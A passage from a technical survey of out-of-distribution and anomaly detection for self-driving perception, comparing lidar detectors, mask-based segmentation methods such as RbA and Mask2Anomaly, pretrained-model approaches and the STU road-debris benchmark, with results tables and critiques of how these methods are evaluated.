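MLUC performs far worse than a detector trained on the unknown classes, even though a box needs only 10% overlap with an unknown object to count as correct. The unknown classes are all vehicles, so the test covers only near-distribution shifts. OSIS does badly here partly because it reports trees and walls as unknown objects, an error that Wong and colleagues' recall figures do not measure.

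### Unknown objects placed into KITTI scans

Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, adapted OOD scores from image classification to PointPillars. Because every object belongs either to a known class or to the detector's background class, they defined OOD relative to the known foreground classes, which were cars, pedestrians and cyclists. A bike rack that the detector labels "pedestrian" is therefore OOD even if similar racks appeared as background in the training data. They studied only objects that the detector drew a box around.

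For each labelled object in the training scans, they collected the feature vectors at the pixels of the matching anchors. At test time, they took the vector belonging to the anchor that had produced the box. They did this for the final feature map and three intermediate layers, and compared several scores:

- the maximum softmax probability;
- entropy and mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout;
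- the Mahalanobis distance and a normalizing flow;
- a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the features of known objects.

KITTI labels only a few classes, and other datasets use different lidar sensors, so Huang and colleagues inserted unknown objects into the KITTI scans. They took these objects from the CARLA simulator, classes that KITTI users normally ignore, background objects that a detector had mistaken for pedestrians, and unusual vehicles in the Waymo dataset, such as diggers and scooters. They adjusted the intensity of each object's points and placed it at its original distance from the sensor, but in a random direction. They kept the result only if the object overlapped nothing, PointPillars gave it a confidence above 0.3, and adding it didn't change the other predictions.

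The table gives the AUROC for each source of objects.

| OOD score | Simulated | Ignored KITTI classes | Mistaken for pedestrians | Waymo vehicles | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 96.0% | 95.6% | 82.8% | 83.2% | 90.0% |
| Dropout entropy | 85.3% | 78.7% | 86.9% | 80.6% | 83.5% |
| Dropout mutual information | 45.0% | 52.1% | 70.6% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.3% | 86.3% | 72.5% | 88.3% | 83.8% |
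| One-class support vector machine | 66.5% | 67.0% | 63.2% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Normalizing flow | 93.6% | 85.8% | 91.7% | 85.4% | 90.3% |

The best score depends on the kind of object. Maximum softmax is best on the simulated objects and the ignored classes, the flow on objects mistaken for pedestrians, and the Mahalanobis distance on the Waymo vehicles. The average therefore depends on how many objects come from each source. The way the objects were selected partly explains this pattern. The detector was confidently wrong on many of the objects mistaken for pedestrians, which puts maximum softmax at a disadvantage.

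Huang and colleagues suggest combining several scores but did not test a combination. They report the feature-based scores only for the layer that best detected the unknown objects, which gives those scores an advantage similar to the one ODIN got from its original tuning.

### Why inserted objects can mislead

Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* that results from scans with inserted objects may not carry over to real roads, because detectors could use clues left by the insertion. A laser beam stops at the first solid surface, so a real sofa leaves an empty strip behind it in the scan, but an inserted sofa has points there that the sensor could not have recorded. The inserted sofa's intensities may also differ from those of its surroundings, and its points may follow another sensor's beam pattern.

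Huang and colleagues defend the missing shadows because PointPillars is trained on scans with similar insertions, since adding cars and pedestrians is a common way to enlarge the dataset. This makes missing shadows less unusual for the detector, but the test is still unfair. The inserted objects lack the shadows that known objects in the test scans have, so a score could still separate the two groups by what lies behind them. The bias could also go the other way if the detector learned during training to associate missing shadows with known objects.

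Kösel and colleagues instead used rare objects already in the nuScenes scans. They kept ten known classes and treated nine others as unknown, including animals, debris, pushchairs and police vehicles. They removed every training scene that contained one of the nine, because the detector would otherwise have learned to treat those objects as background. This cut the training data by about 35% but lowered the detector's mean AP on the known classes only from 55.6% to 54.1%.

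The validation scans have 4,513 labelled unknown objects and about 188,000 known ones. (The paper's printed total for known objects is 204,528, but its class counts add up to 187,528.) The unaltered scans have realistic shadows and intensities, but the mix of unknown objects is narrow. Things that people push or pull make up 74% of them. There are 620 pieces of debris, 37 animals and no wheelchairs. The 103 police vehicles and ambulances are labelled unknown, but some may have nearly the same shape as known vehicles, and a car would usually be right to treat them as ordinary vehicles.

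A predicted box enters the evaluation only if its centre lies within half a metre of a labelled object's centre. The scores therefore leave out unknown objects with no predicted box and predicted boxes around anything unlabelled. In one scene, the OOD detector flagged a signboard that CenterPoint had classified as a pedestrian, but this useful detection did not count towards the scores.

### Outliers made from known objects

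Most lidar datasets have few labelled unknown objects to train on. Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2023), in *LS-VOS*, made substitutes in feature space, as VOS does for camera detectors, but without assuming that the features are Gaussian. An autoencoder compresses the features of a known object into a shorter vector z, adds noise, and reconstructs a feature vector from the result:

v = decoder(z + β(α + u))

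Each element of u is a random number between 0 and 1, while α and β set the strength of the noise. Stronger noise produces outliers farther from known objects. A small additional output learns to give high scores to these outliers and to the detector's actual false detections.

Piroli and colleagues report that this improves outlier detection while keeping object detection accurate, but they use "outlier" to mean a false detection, such as roadside vegetation mistaken for a pedestrian. In their tests, a box counts as an outlier if it overlaps a labelled vehicle by less than 70%, or a labelled pedestrian or cyclist by less than 50%. A correctly recognised car whose box overlaps by 65% would therefore be an outlier. Because LS-VOS detects errors rather than novel objects, its scores are not comparable with those for new kinds of object.

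Kösel and colleagues selected half of the known objects with at least five points and distorted them by multiplying the length, width and height of each by separate random factors. Each factor has an 80% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.5, and otherwise lies between 1.5 and 3. For example, factors of 0.3, 0.4 and 2 turn a car 4.5 m long, 1.9 m wide and 1.6 m high into an object 1.35 m long, 0.76 m wide and 3.2 m high, which no longer resembles a car.

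CenterPoint stays frozen. A small three-layer network receives the features at each box's centre, the box dimensions and the logits, and learns to tell distorted objects from unaltered ones. This network adds about 2 milliseconds per scan. Because CenterPoint often predicts no box for heavily distorted objects, training uses their labelled boxes instead.

In this benchmark, FPR95 is again a miss rate, counted over the unknown objects that received a box. The method lowered it to 37.0%, from 44.6% for maximum softmax, and raised AP for unknown objects from 13.7% to 24.7%. AUROC hardly changed, from 88.9% to 89.0%. The normalizing flow, which had the best overall results with inserted objects, was the worst method here, with an AUROC of 67.0% and large differences between training runs. The detector and dataset also changed, so this doesn't prove that the inserted objects had inflated the flow's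 results, but it does show that the earlier ranking is not very reliable.

Even at a miss rate of 37%, there are many false alarms. If CenterPoint boxed every labelled object in the validation set, these rates would give about 2,800 correct alarms and 9,400 false ones, a precision of 23%.

### How evaluation settings change the result

Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2024), in *HD-OOD3D*, kept the frozen CenterPoint and the small trained network but tested on Argoverse 2, which has denser scans. They treated 11 rare classes as unknown, including dogs, wheelchairs, motorcycles and school buses. They call methods with an additional trained network "two-stage" and those that use only the detector's outputs "single-stage".

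The main HD-OOD3D experiment does not support the claim that two-stage methods are better at finding unknown objects, because the two-stage networks learned from labelled examples of the 11 "unknown" classes, while ODIN and the other single-stage scores did not use any. With these labels, HD-OOD3D had an AP of 20.0% and a miss rate of 51.1%, compared with 9.8% and 61.6% for ODIN.

Soum-Fontez and colleagues also trained their network without the labels, trying several substitutes for unknown objects. The best was "top-5 labelling", which takes the detector's five most confident boxes that overlap no labelled known object and treats them as unknown.

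| Training outliers | AUROC | Miss rate | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise added to features | 66.5% | 84.5% | 3.7% |
| Inserted furniture and other models | 70.6% | 78.7% | 5.0% |
| Blends of two known objects | 72.1% | 72.4% | 7.4% |
| Rescaled known objects | 77.2% | 75.3% | 6.3% |
| Top-5 labelling | 81.9% | 68.2% | 8.8% |
| Labelled unknown objects | 86.8% | 51.1% | 20.0% |
| None (ODIN) | 85.9% | 61.6% | 9.8% |

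The paper reports the AUROC of the version with labelled unknowns as 86.8% in some tables and 88.6% in others. On all three measures, ODIN beats every version trained without labels. Top-5 labelling also needs training scans that contain unknown objects and a detector that already draws boxes around them.

Soum-Fontez and colleagues favour HD-OOD3D over the earlier network of Kösel and colleagues partly because the earlier network's AP for known objects falls to 70.5% in their tests. They interpret this as damage to the detector, but a calculation error is more likely. The detector is frozen, and known objects are so numerous in this test that even random scores should give an AP above 90%.

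Their analysis of the evaluation settings is more useful. Using the same trained network throughout, they varied the minimum confidence a box needs to enter the test and the maximum distance between its centre and a labelled object's centre. The last column is the share of unknown objects that have a box, multiplied by the share of those that the network flags.

| Minimum confidence | Maximum distance | Unknown objects with a box | AUROC | Miss rate | Unknown objects found |
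|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tested | 2.0 m | 38.9% | 84.9% | 62.8% | 14.5% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 m | 26.2% | 88.6% | 51.1% | 12.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 m | 11.7% | 91.4% | 38.7% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 m | 7.6% | 93.6% | 32.6% | 5.1% |

The settings with the best AUROC and miss rate find the fewest unknown objects. A stricter confidence limit removes boxes that are hard to judge, so the unknown objects inside them are left out of the calculation. The distance limit changes which boxes count as matches but not what the car detects. Soum-Fontez and colleagues recommend a confidence limit of 0.3 and a distance limit of 2 metres, under which only 12.9% of the unknown objects in nuScenes enter the calculation. They ask other researchers to state both limits and the detector's recall.

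### Matching lidar features to words

In *ALOOD*, Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026) returned to nuScenes with a method that needs no substitute unknown objects. They wrote a sentence for every known object in training, such as "This object is a pedestrian", often adding its position, size and direction. The text half of CLIP, an image-and-text model, turns each sentence into a vector, and a small network on top of the frozen CenterPoint learns to turn the object's lidar features into a similar vector.

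At test time, ALOOD compares the vector v of each box with the text vectors tᵢ of the ten known classes:

s(x) = −‖v‖ · maxᵢ cos(v, tᵢ)

The class sentences never change, so the car can store their vectors and doesn't need to run CLIP. ALOOD doesn't identify what an unknown object is, since it compares each box only with the known classes.

ALOOD's score is the existing maximum-logit score, computed with a new last layer whose class weights are text vectors scaled to length one. Multiplying the cosine by the length of v gives the dot product of v with a scaled text vector, which is how a last layer without bias terms computes a logit. Language affects the score through the choice of class weights and through training.

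The table compares methods on the same nuScenes benchmark, using CenterPoint with either small cubes (voxels) or pillars as its first step.

| Detector and method | Miss rate | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxels, maximum softmax | 44.6% | 88.9% | 13.7% |
| Voxels, energy | 73.8% | 82.2% | 5.3% |
| Voxels, rescaled objects | 37.0% | 89.0% | 24.7% |
| Voxels, ALOOD | 37.3% | 90.2% | 21.5% |
| Pillars, maximum softmax | 46.0% | 90.4% | 19.3% |
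| Pillars, energy | 89.2% | 78.8% | 5.7% |
| Pillars, rescaled objects | 66.7% | 84.2% | 10.2% |
| Pillars, ALOOD | 38.8% | 91.2% | 24.7% |

ALOOD and the rescaling method perform about equally on the voxel detector, but rescaling does worse than plain maximum softmax on the pillar detector, while ALOOD keeps its advantage. Kösel and colleagues take this as evidence that ALOOD generalises better, though both detectors are versions of CenterPoint and were tested on the same scans.

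It is less clear how much of the gain comes from language. Removing the box dimensions from ALOOD's input raises the miss rate from 37.3% to 46.4%, whereas removing position and size from the sentences raises it only to 38.6%. Rewording the sentences changes the miss rate by less than a percentage point. The experiments do not include a test with arbitrary vectors in place of the text vectors, which would show whether the meaning of the class names matters.

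## 2023–2026: mask-based segmentation and pretrained vision models

An ordinary segmentation network classifies each pixel separately, so its OOD scores are often patchy, with false alarms along the borders between known regions. A mask-based network proposes whole regions and then classifies them. In the 2025 comparison by Shoeb and colleagues, four of the five detectors with the highest AP on the obstacle track use Mask2Former, a mask-based network. Other recent detectors take their features or masks from large vision models pretrained on huge image collections.

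### From queries to pixel scores

Mask2Former typically has 100 queries, which are vectors that it learns in training and then refines using the features of each new image. Each query i outputs a mask mᵢ and a set of class probabilities pᵢ. The mask gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1 for belonging to the query's region. The probabilities cover the K known classes and a "no object" option. The score of class k at a pixel adds up the contributions of all queries:

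q_k = Σᵢ pᵢ(k) · mᵢ

If a query gives its region a 96% probability of being road and a pixel's membership value for that region is 0.99, the query adds 0.95 to the pixel's road score.

Unlike softmax probabilities, which must sum to one, a pixel's class scores in Mask2Former can all be close to zero, because the pixel can lie outside the masks of every known class. The network can therefore give a sofa on the road low scores for all known classes, provided that no query includes the sofa in its road mask.

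Training matches each labelled region to one query, so queries tend to specialise. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) tested this in *RbA* by keeping only the specialised query for each class. Segmentation quality hardly changed for most classes but dropped for rare ones such as trains, trucks and buses. Most specialised queries therefore behave roughly like independent yes-or-no classifiers, each for one class.

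### RbA: rejected by all classes

Suppose each class has its own probability and a pixel can belong to only one class. The probability that it belongs to none of them is then

P(unknown) = 1 − Σₖ P(class k)

Nayal and colleagues use tanh(q_k) as the probability of class k, because tanh turns positive scores into values between 0 and 1. They drop the constant 1, which doesn't affect the ranking, and obtain the OOD score

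s(x) = −Σₖ tanh(q_k)

The table applies this to three invented pixels and compares it with the negative maximum class score. All class scores not shown are zero.

| Pixel | Two largest class scores | Negative maximum | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 0.95, 0.02 | −0.95 | −0.76 |
| Sofa | 0.10, 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Border of road and pavement | 0.48, 0.47 | −0.48 | −0.88 |

Both scores rank the sofa as the most suspicious. The maximum ranks the border second because neither class has a high score there. RbA adds the two moderate scores, so it ranks the border as even less suspicious than the asphalt, which removes a common source of false alarms.

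Adding the class scores could also make RbA miss a near-distribution shift. If an unfamiliar vehicle had scores of 0.3 for car, truck and bus, its RbA score would be −0.87, almost the same as the border's. Nayal and colleagues found several weak class scores on ambiguous background too, and they consider RbA's low OOD scores there an advantage. However, an unfamiliar vehicle with similar class scores would get a similarly low OOD score.

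The scores are also not calibrated probabilities. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, a pixel with a perfect class score of 1 would still be given a 24% chance of being unknown. This doesn't matter for ranking pixels.

Most of RbA's high AP comes from the network rather than its scoring formula. The next table compares anomaly scores on the same Mask2Former, using RoadAnomaly and the public images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found.

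| OOD score | RoadAnomaly AP | RoadAnomaly FPR95 | Fishyscapes AP | Fishyscapes FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class score | 77.3% | 16.9% | 58.5% | 22.1% |
| RbA, no outliers | 78.5% | 11.8% | 61.0% | 10.6% |
| RbA, with outliers | 85.4% | 6.9% | 70.8% | 6.3% |

Without outlier training, RbA raises AP by only one to three points but clearly lowers FPR95. The backbone, the part of the network that extracts image features, has a much larger effect. Replacing the transformer backbone Swin-B with the convolutional ResNet-101 lowers RbA's AP on RoadAnomaly from 78.5% to 38.1%. Nayal and colleagues also cut the number of decoder layers from nine to one, because extra layers improved segmentation of the known classes but made unknown objects harder to detect.

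For outlier training, Nayal and colleagues pasted objects from 300 COCO photographs into Cityscapes scenes and retrained only the last layers, which hold 0.21% of the network's parameters. The mIoU fell only slightly, from 82.25% to 82.20%. Shoeb and colleagues lost 2.5 points in their own run, which might be partly because they retrained more of the network. When Nayal and colleagues retrained the whole network, mIoU fell by 1.4 points.

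Nayal and colleagues use the loss max(0, 5 − s(x))² for a pasted pixel. They report that it works better than a squared error with a target of 5, with an AP of 85.4% against 80.7% on RoadAnomaly. But s(x) is never positive, so the two printed formulas give the same loss for every possible score. The gap must come from some other difference between the experiments. Random variation is unlikely to explain it, because AP varied by only about 0.1 points between repeated runs.

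### Mask2Anomaly, EAM and UNO

Switching to a mask-based network does not by itself ensure good anomaly detection. In *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023) applied the maximum-probability score to an ordinary Mask2Former with a small ResNet-50 backbone. It had an AP of 10.6% and an FPR95 of 89.4% on the public images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found. Their method, Mask2Anomaly, makes three changes.

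The first concerns attention, the step in which each query collects information from the image. In Mask2Former, a query uses only pixels inside the mask it predicted one layer earlier. An unknown object in the background may lie outside all of these masks and contribute nothing. Rai and colleagues add a second attention term for the pixels outside the mask:

X_new = softmax(M_in + QKᵀ)V + softmax(M_out + QKᵀ)V + X

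X contains the query features, Q is computed from them, and K and V come from the image. M_in is zero inside the previous mask and −∞ outside it, so the pixels outside get no weight. M_out does the reverse. This change alone raised AP to 32.4%, lowered FPR95 to 26.0%, and raised mIoU from 77.4% to 80.5%.

The second change is an outlier loss on pasted COCO objects. Let f = 1 − maxₖ q_k, so that f is high when no class fits. The loss is ½f² for a known pixel and ½max(0, 0.75 − f)² for a pasted one. (The printed formula has −maxₖ q_k in place of f, which would push the class scores of known pixels towards zero as well. The accompanying text describes the opposite aim.)

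The third change removes false alarms after the network has run. Rai and colleagues assume that unknown hazards are countable objects, so they set the OOD score to zero wherever the network predicts an uncountable region such as sky, building or vegetation. They keep the scores on road because unknown objects often lie there. Together with outlier training, this filter lowered FPR95 from 24.1% to 9.5%.

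Without outlier training, however, FPR95 was 87.1% with the filter and 26.0% without it, probably because the filter erased more than 5% of the unknown pixels, which the network had labelled as building, vegetation or something similar. The filter would also erase the load of hay that an earlier segmentation network labelled "vegetation". Outlier training seems to prevent many such errors, at least for the objects in this test.

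EAM, another method from 2023, combines OOD scores from the region classifier and the pixel classifier. Its outlier training uses Mask2Former's "no object" option to train every mask to exclude the pasted objects.

UNO, from 2024, extends EAM with a query and a class of its own for unknown objects. Zhao and colleagues give its score as the sum of two terms, one for the unknown class and one for the lack of a confident known class:

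s(x) = P(unknown) − max over known classes P(class k)

Suppose a border pixel has probabilities of 0.50 for road, 0.45 for pavement and 0.02 for unknown, while a sofa pixel has 0.50 for road and 0.40 for unknown. Maximum softmax cannot separate them because both have a maximum of 0.50, but UNO gives the border −0.48 and the sofa −0.10. Zhao and colleagues caution that the extra class may bias the uncertainty estimate. The network learns the unknown class from pasted objects, so P(unknown) is most reliable for objects that resemble them.

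Shoeb and colleagues list these results for the obstacle track. Overlap is again the mean sIoU of the true obstacles.

| Method | AP | FPR95 | Overlap | Region precision | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA, no outliers | 87.85% | 3.33% | 47.44% | 56.16% | 50.42% |
| RbA, with outliers | 95.12% | 0.08% | 53.34% | 59.08% | 57.44% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 93.22% | 0.20% | 55.72% | 75.42% | 68.15% |
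| UNO | 93.19% | 0.16% | 70.97% | 72.17% | 77.65% |
| EAM | 92.87% | 0.52% | 65.85% | 76.50% | 75.58% |

The original RbA paper reports an AP of 91.8% and an F1 of 60.9% for the version with outliers. Shoeb and colleagues describe RbA with Swin-L, a larger backbone than the original Swin-B, so they may have listed a later version. If so, the larger network was better at detecting obstacle pixels but slightly worse at detecting whole obstacles.

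### Different winners for pixels and obstacles

With outlier training, RbA has the highest AP of the four methods but the lowest F1, 20 points below UNO. One reason is that small errors in outline matter much more for small obstacles. Suppose a detector flags every pixel of two obstacles, one 200 by 200 pixels and the other 20 by 20, plus a rim of road five pixels wide around each. Of the 45,000 pixels it flags, 90% are correct.

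The small obstacle, however, fills only 400 of the 900 pixels in its flagged region, or 44%. At τ = 0.5, the benchmark counts the obstacle as missed and the flagged region as a false alarm. With one obstacle found, one missed and one false alarm, F1 is 50%, even though the detector flagged both obstacles completely.

The threshold is another reason. AP covers all thresholds, but F1 depends on a single threshold, which the benchmark chooses by pixel-level F1, where large obstacles have the most influence. That threshold may be too low to outline a small obstacle cleanly, or so high that a partly detected one splits into pieces. UNO's higher overlap and region precision fit this explanation, though the published scores don't distinguish poor outlines from obstacles that RbA missed entirely.

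UNO's lead also comes from only eight scenes. Shoeb and colleagues report no LostAndFound-NoKnown results for UNO, EAM or Mask2Anomaly. On that dataset, RbA with outliers has an AP of 79.25% and an FPR95 of 22.57%, compared with an FPR95 of 0.08% on the obstacle track. The higher FPR95 is surprising because LostAndFound-NoKnown looks much more like the training data. More than 5% of its unknown pixels must have quite low OOD scores, perhaps because road masks cover some small obstacles.

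### PixOOD and UEM: pretrained features

PixOOD needs no outliers for training and takes its features from a frozen DINOv2 network. The appearance of a class can vary (a road can be dry, wet or cobbled), so PixOOD first condenses the training features of each class into a representation of that variety. It then projects the features into a two-dimensional space for each class, where it sets a calibrated boundary between known and unknown.

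PixOOD performs well on road obstacles, but those results don't carry over to complete street scenes. Its AP of 88.90% on the obstacle track is slightly higher than that of RbA without outliers, and its 85.07% is the highest AP in the survey's LostAndFound-NoKnown table. On RoadAnomaly21, where the evaluation covers the whole scene and objects vary widely in size, Zhao and colleagues list an FPR95 of 54.33% and a component F1 of 19.82% for PixOOD. UNO's FPR95 there is 2.00%.

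UEM trains a separate module on DINOv2 features and leaves the original segmentation network untouched, so its known-class labels and mIoU stay the same. The module learns one distribution from known classes and another from stand-in unknown objects. The OOD score compares them:

s(x) = log p_out(z) − log p_in(z)

where z is the feature vector of a pixel. A density model of known classes alone would flag a rare but familiar truck simply because few training trucks look like it. The ratio flags the truck only if its features fit the stand-in unknowns better than the known classes. This helps if the stand-ins are varied enough, but a new kind of object can be unlikely under both distributions, and then the ratio may go either way.

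UEM worked better with DINOv2 features than with Swin features from ordinary supervised training or with CLIP features. The survey lists two versions of the module:

| Version | Obstacle track AP | Region precision | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 94.38% | 41.20% | 43.30% |
| Generative | 88.30% | 59.20% | 50.90% |

Pixels and whole obstacles again give different winners. The discriminative version ranks individual pixels better, but its flagged regions contain more ordinary road.

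### Masks from Segment Anything

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines an object when a user or another program marks it with a prompt, such as a point or a box. Its training data included 11 million images and more than a billion masks. SAM doesn't depend on a list of classes, which makes it attractive for outlining unknown objects.

Shoeb and other colleagues developed LR, which computes a likelihood ratio from SAM's features and scores whole masks. It has the highest component F1 in both of the survey's tables, 78.40% on the obstacle track and 72.60% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. LR explicitly uses the rule that only the road is evaluated, so these results are weaker evidence of how well it works on complete scenes.

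As mentioned in the first section, LR has an AP of 83.70% but an FPR95 of 100% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. This can happen if some obstacles have no mask. Suppose 0.8% of all pixels are unknown, about the share in this dataset. A detector gives high scores to 85% of the unknown pixels, with a precision of about 98%, and gives the other 15% the same minimum score as the ordinary road. The high-scoring unknown pixels contribute about 0.85 × 0.98, or 83%, to AP, and the rest add almost nothing.

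Catching 95% of the unknown pixels then means flagging every pixel with the minimum score, including all the ordinary road. Unknown pixels probably get the minimum score because SAM, as Shoeb and colleagues explain, assigns no mask to an object without a prompt. On the obstacle track, LR has an FPR95 of 0.20%, so at least 95% of the unknown pixels there have useful scores.

Other methods choose SAM's prompts with an existing OOD detector:

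- UGainS places points in the suspicious areas of an RbA score map, spacing them as far apart as possible. On RoadAnomaly, its FPR95 is worse than that of RbA alone when both use outlier training, which Zhao and colleagues link to noisy score maps.
- S2M trains a small network to draw boxes around suspicious areas, because a single false alarm can mislead a point more easily than a box. It has an FPR95 of 0.02% and an F1 of 64.96% on the obstacle track, and 1.04% and 60.4% on RoadAnomaly21.

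Neither can recover an object that the first detector misses. S2M's box network may also overlook very small obstacles.

### Boxes, road outlines and text

*OoDDINO* (2025) uses boxes to choose thresholds instead of outlines. It builds on Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for objects matching a text description:

1. Grounding DINO receives the image, a text prompt and three maps from a segmentation network: the predicted labels, the softmax entropy and a second measure of confidence. It draws boxes around likely unknown objects.
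2. A frozen detector, either RbA or the outlier-trained RPL, computes the usual OOD score for every pixel.
3. Two small networks choose separate thresholds for the pixels inside and outside the boxes.

A lower threshold inside a box can recover the whole object, while a higher one outside suppresses scattered false alarms. On the obstacle track, adding OoDDINO to RbA raised AP from 91.8% to 94.5% and F1 from 60.9% to 89.9%. The much larger gain in F1 supports the view that RbA's weakness on whole obstacles comes partly from its thresholds.

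The gain is less consistent on RoadAnomaly21, where F1 rose from 46.8% to 54.9% but AP fell from 90.9% to 85.6% and overlap from 55.7% to 46.2%. The method also depends heavily on good boxes. When plain Grounding DINO supplied the boxes and everything outside them counted as normal, RPL's AP on obstacle images fell from 96.9% to 77.1%. These figures probably come from the 30 public validation images, because *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* lists the same RPL score for that set.

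The road-aware method, from 2026, extends Maskomaly and needs no retraining or outlier data. Maskomaly combines two maps from Mask2Former. One map starts with a score of 1 everywhere and lowers it wherever a query predicts a known class with high confidence. The other collects the regions of four queries that tend to respond to unknown objects. The road-aware method adds the gaps in the road mask. A gap gets an OOD score of 0.99 if CLIP does not match it to any of the 19 Cityscapes classes with a confidence above 0.8.

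On the public images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, this raised AP to 67.4%, from 17.2% for Maskomaly. Adding vague prompts such as "something unusual in a driving scene" raised it to 75.0%. On the 30 public obstacle images, AP rose from 88.5% to 93.2%, still below RPL, and the vague prompts made no difference. These results come from small public sets, so they are not comparable with the obstacle-track table.

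The method takes the road mask from query 20 and Maskomaly's second map from queries 31, 32, 49 and 83. Researchers found these query numbers by inspecting one trained network. Training does not fix which query learns which class, so engineers would probably have to find new numbers after every retraining. This weakens the claim that the method is easy to add to an existing system.

*Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025) brings text into the network by combining Mask2Anomaly's mask-based design with MaskCLIP, an adaptation of CLIP for segmentation.

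### Model size and speed

The versions of RbA, UNO and EAM in the survey use the Swin-L backbone, which has about 200 million parameters. Shoeb and colleagues consider this impractical for real-time use in a car. They suggest storing the network's numbers at lower precision or training a smaller network to imitate it. Neither survey's results tables include running times.

A model with a smaller backbone can nearly match one with a larger backbone on some data. On the public images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, Mask2Anomaly with ResNet-50 has an AP of 69.4%, against 70.8% for RbA with Swin-B. The gap is wider on RoadAnomaly, where Mask2Anomaly has 79.7% and RbA has 85.4%. Mask2Anomaly's extra attention raises the computation per image from 226 to 258 billion operations, about 14%. Rai and colleagues also emphasise that it has only 23 million trainable parameters. This reduces memory use and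 time during training, but the car still has to run the frozen parameters.

Frozen pretrained models can also add computation. UEM needs DINOv2 features even though the original segmentation network stays unchanged, and OoDDINO runs Grounding DINO alongside a complete OOD detector. A car whose segmentation network already uses DINOv2 could share the features and avoid much of the extra computation, whereas SAM or Grounding DINO would usually be an additional large network.

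### Are the objects still unknown?

The benchmarks count an object as unknown if it falls outside the 19 Cityscapes classes, even if a pretrained model's training data included similar objects. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, which almost certainly include many sofas, dogs and cardboard boxes. A sofa can therefore be outside the car's list of classes while its features closely resemble those of images in the pretraining data.

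Pretraining on images that include sofas is mostly an advantage for a car, because features that already distinguish sofas from asphalt make a sofa easier to flag. But a good score on sofas shows that the detector can flag a familiar kind of object that has no label, and is only weak evidence that it can flag objects that were also rare or absent in pretraining.

Earlier detectors had a milder form of the same problem, since many used backbones pretrained on ImageNet, and outlier training adds objects from COCO. Shoeb and colleagues ask whether objects still count as out-of-distribution once a network has trained on them. Large-scale pretraining makes the question harder to settle, because researchers would have to search an enormous dataset to find out which objects it contains.

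The pretraining data may also include the test images themselves, particularly those in RoadAnomaly and RoadAnomaly21, which come from the web. The regular updates with new web images planned for Fishyscapes would avoid this problem, but Zhao and colleagues report that none have appeared since August 2022. Even with a new photograph of a sofa, which the model could not have memorised, the pretraining data would still include many other sofas.

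## 2022–2026: lidar segmentation and real road debris

A lidar box detector can only score objects it draws a box around. A segmentation network labels every point, so it can give each point on a sofa in the road its own OOD score. For several years, researchers tested these per-point scores mainly by withholding some classes in existing datasets from training, because public scans of real road debris were scarce.

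### Held-out classes

The usual dataset for these tests is SemanticKITTI, which has a class label for each point in KITTI's 64-beam scans. REAL, a 2022 method by Cen and colleagues, adds outputs for the unknown class to a segmentation network and trains them on known objects resized until they no longer fit their class. *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* (2024) reports that REAL held out "other vehicle" as its unknown class.

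The 2023 adversarial prototype method works on features and needs no additional outlier data. *LiON* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets the network abstain from all known classes, much as PEBAL does for camera images, and learns a penalty for abstaining at each point. Its synthetic outliers vary in object type, size and laser sampling pattern.

*Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) lists results for these methods beside scores computed on Mask4Former, a newer mask-based network for lidar.

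| Method | Network | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL | Cylinder3D | 84.90% | 20.08% |
| Adversarial prototypes | Cylinder3D | 85.60% | 36.10% |
| LiON | Cylinder3D | 92.69% | 44.68% |
| Maximum logit | Mask4Former | 90.73% | 53.86% |
| UEM | Mask4Former | 93.15% | 61.73% |

Plain maximum logit has a higher AP than all three specialised methods but a lower AUROC than LiON. The newer network may explain some of this. The held-out classes may also differ, and with them the share of unknown points, since Li and colleagues use "other structure" and "other object" rather than "other vehicle".

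Tests of this kind use ordinary parts of a street, such as unlabelled roadside structures, and leave out the most important hazards, such as a ladder in the lane. The held-out objects can also remain in the training scans as points without a usable label. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) found that current methods were highly sensitive to objects that were present but ignored in training. A detector could therefore do well on rubbish bins but still be poor at finding objects that were absent from the training scans.

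### Real objects on the road

STU, published in May 2025, tests detectors on objects absent from their training data. Nekrasov and colleagues mounted a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras on a car and recorded 70 sequences with unknown objects. They staged 68 of them on quiet roads. Two people watched for traffic, a third placed the objects, and a fourth drove past at up to 50 km/h. The other two sequences show objects the team came across on public roads.

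The staged objects include chairs, buckets, ladders, umbrellas, yoga mats and stuffed animals. Nekrasov and colleagues chose them to avoid overlap with the miscellaneous objects in SemanticKITTI and nuScenes. Street furniture such as parking meters, which appears in the training scans without a usable label, is not scored. The distinction is not fully consistent, because indoor rubbish bins count as unknown while street bins are ignored.

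The benchmark has 19 validation sequences and 51 test sequences with hidden labels. Some objects are up to 150 metres away, but it scores only points within 50 metres, where SemanticKITTI's labels end. It also excludes objects with fewer than five points. At 50 metres, neighbouring beams of this lidar are about 31 cm apart, so a bucket may return only one row of points.

For object scores, a predicted group of points counts as correct if it overlaps a true object by more than 50%. The table shows test set results for the baselines, which all use Mask4Former. The last column is calculated from the published recall and F1.

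| Method | AP | FPR95 | Object recall | Object precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5.17% | 58.05% | 16.75% | 7.6% |
| Class trained on void points | 3.92% | 78.60% | 17.64% | 5.3% |
| Maximum logit | 0.95% | 81.49% | 26.14% | 1.1% |
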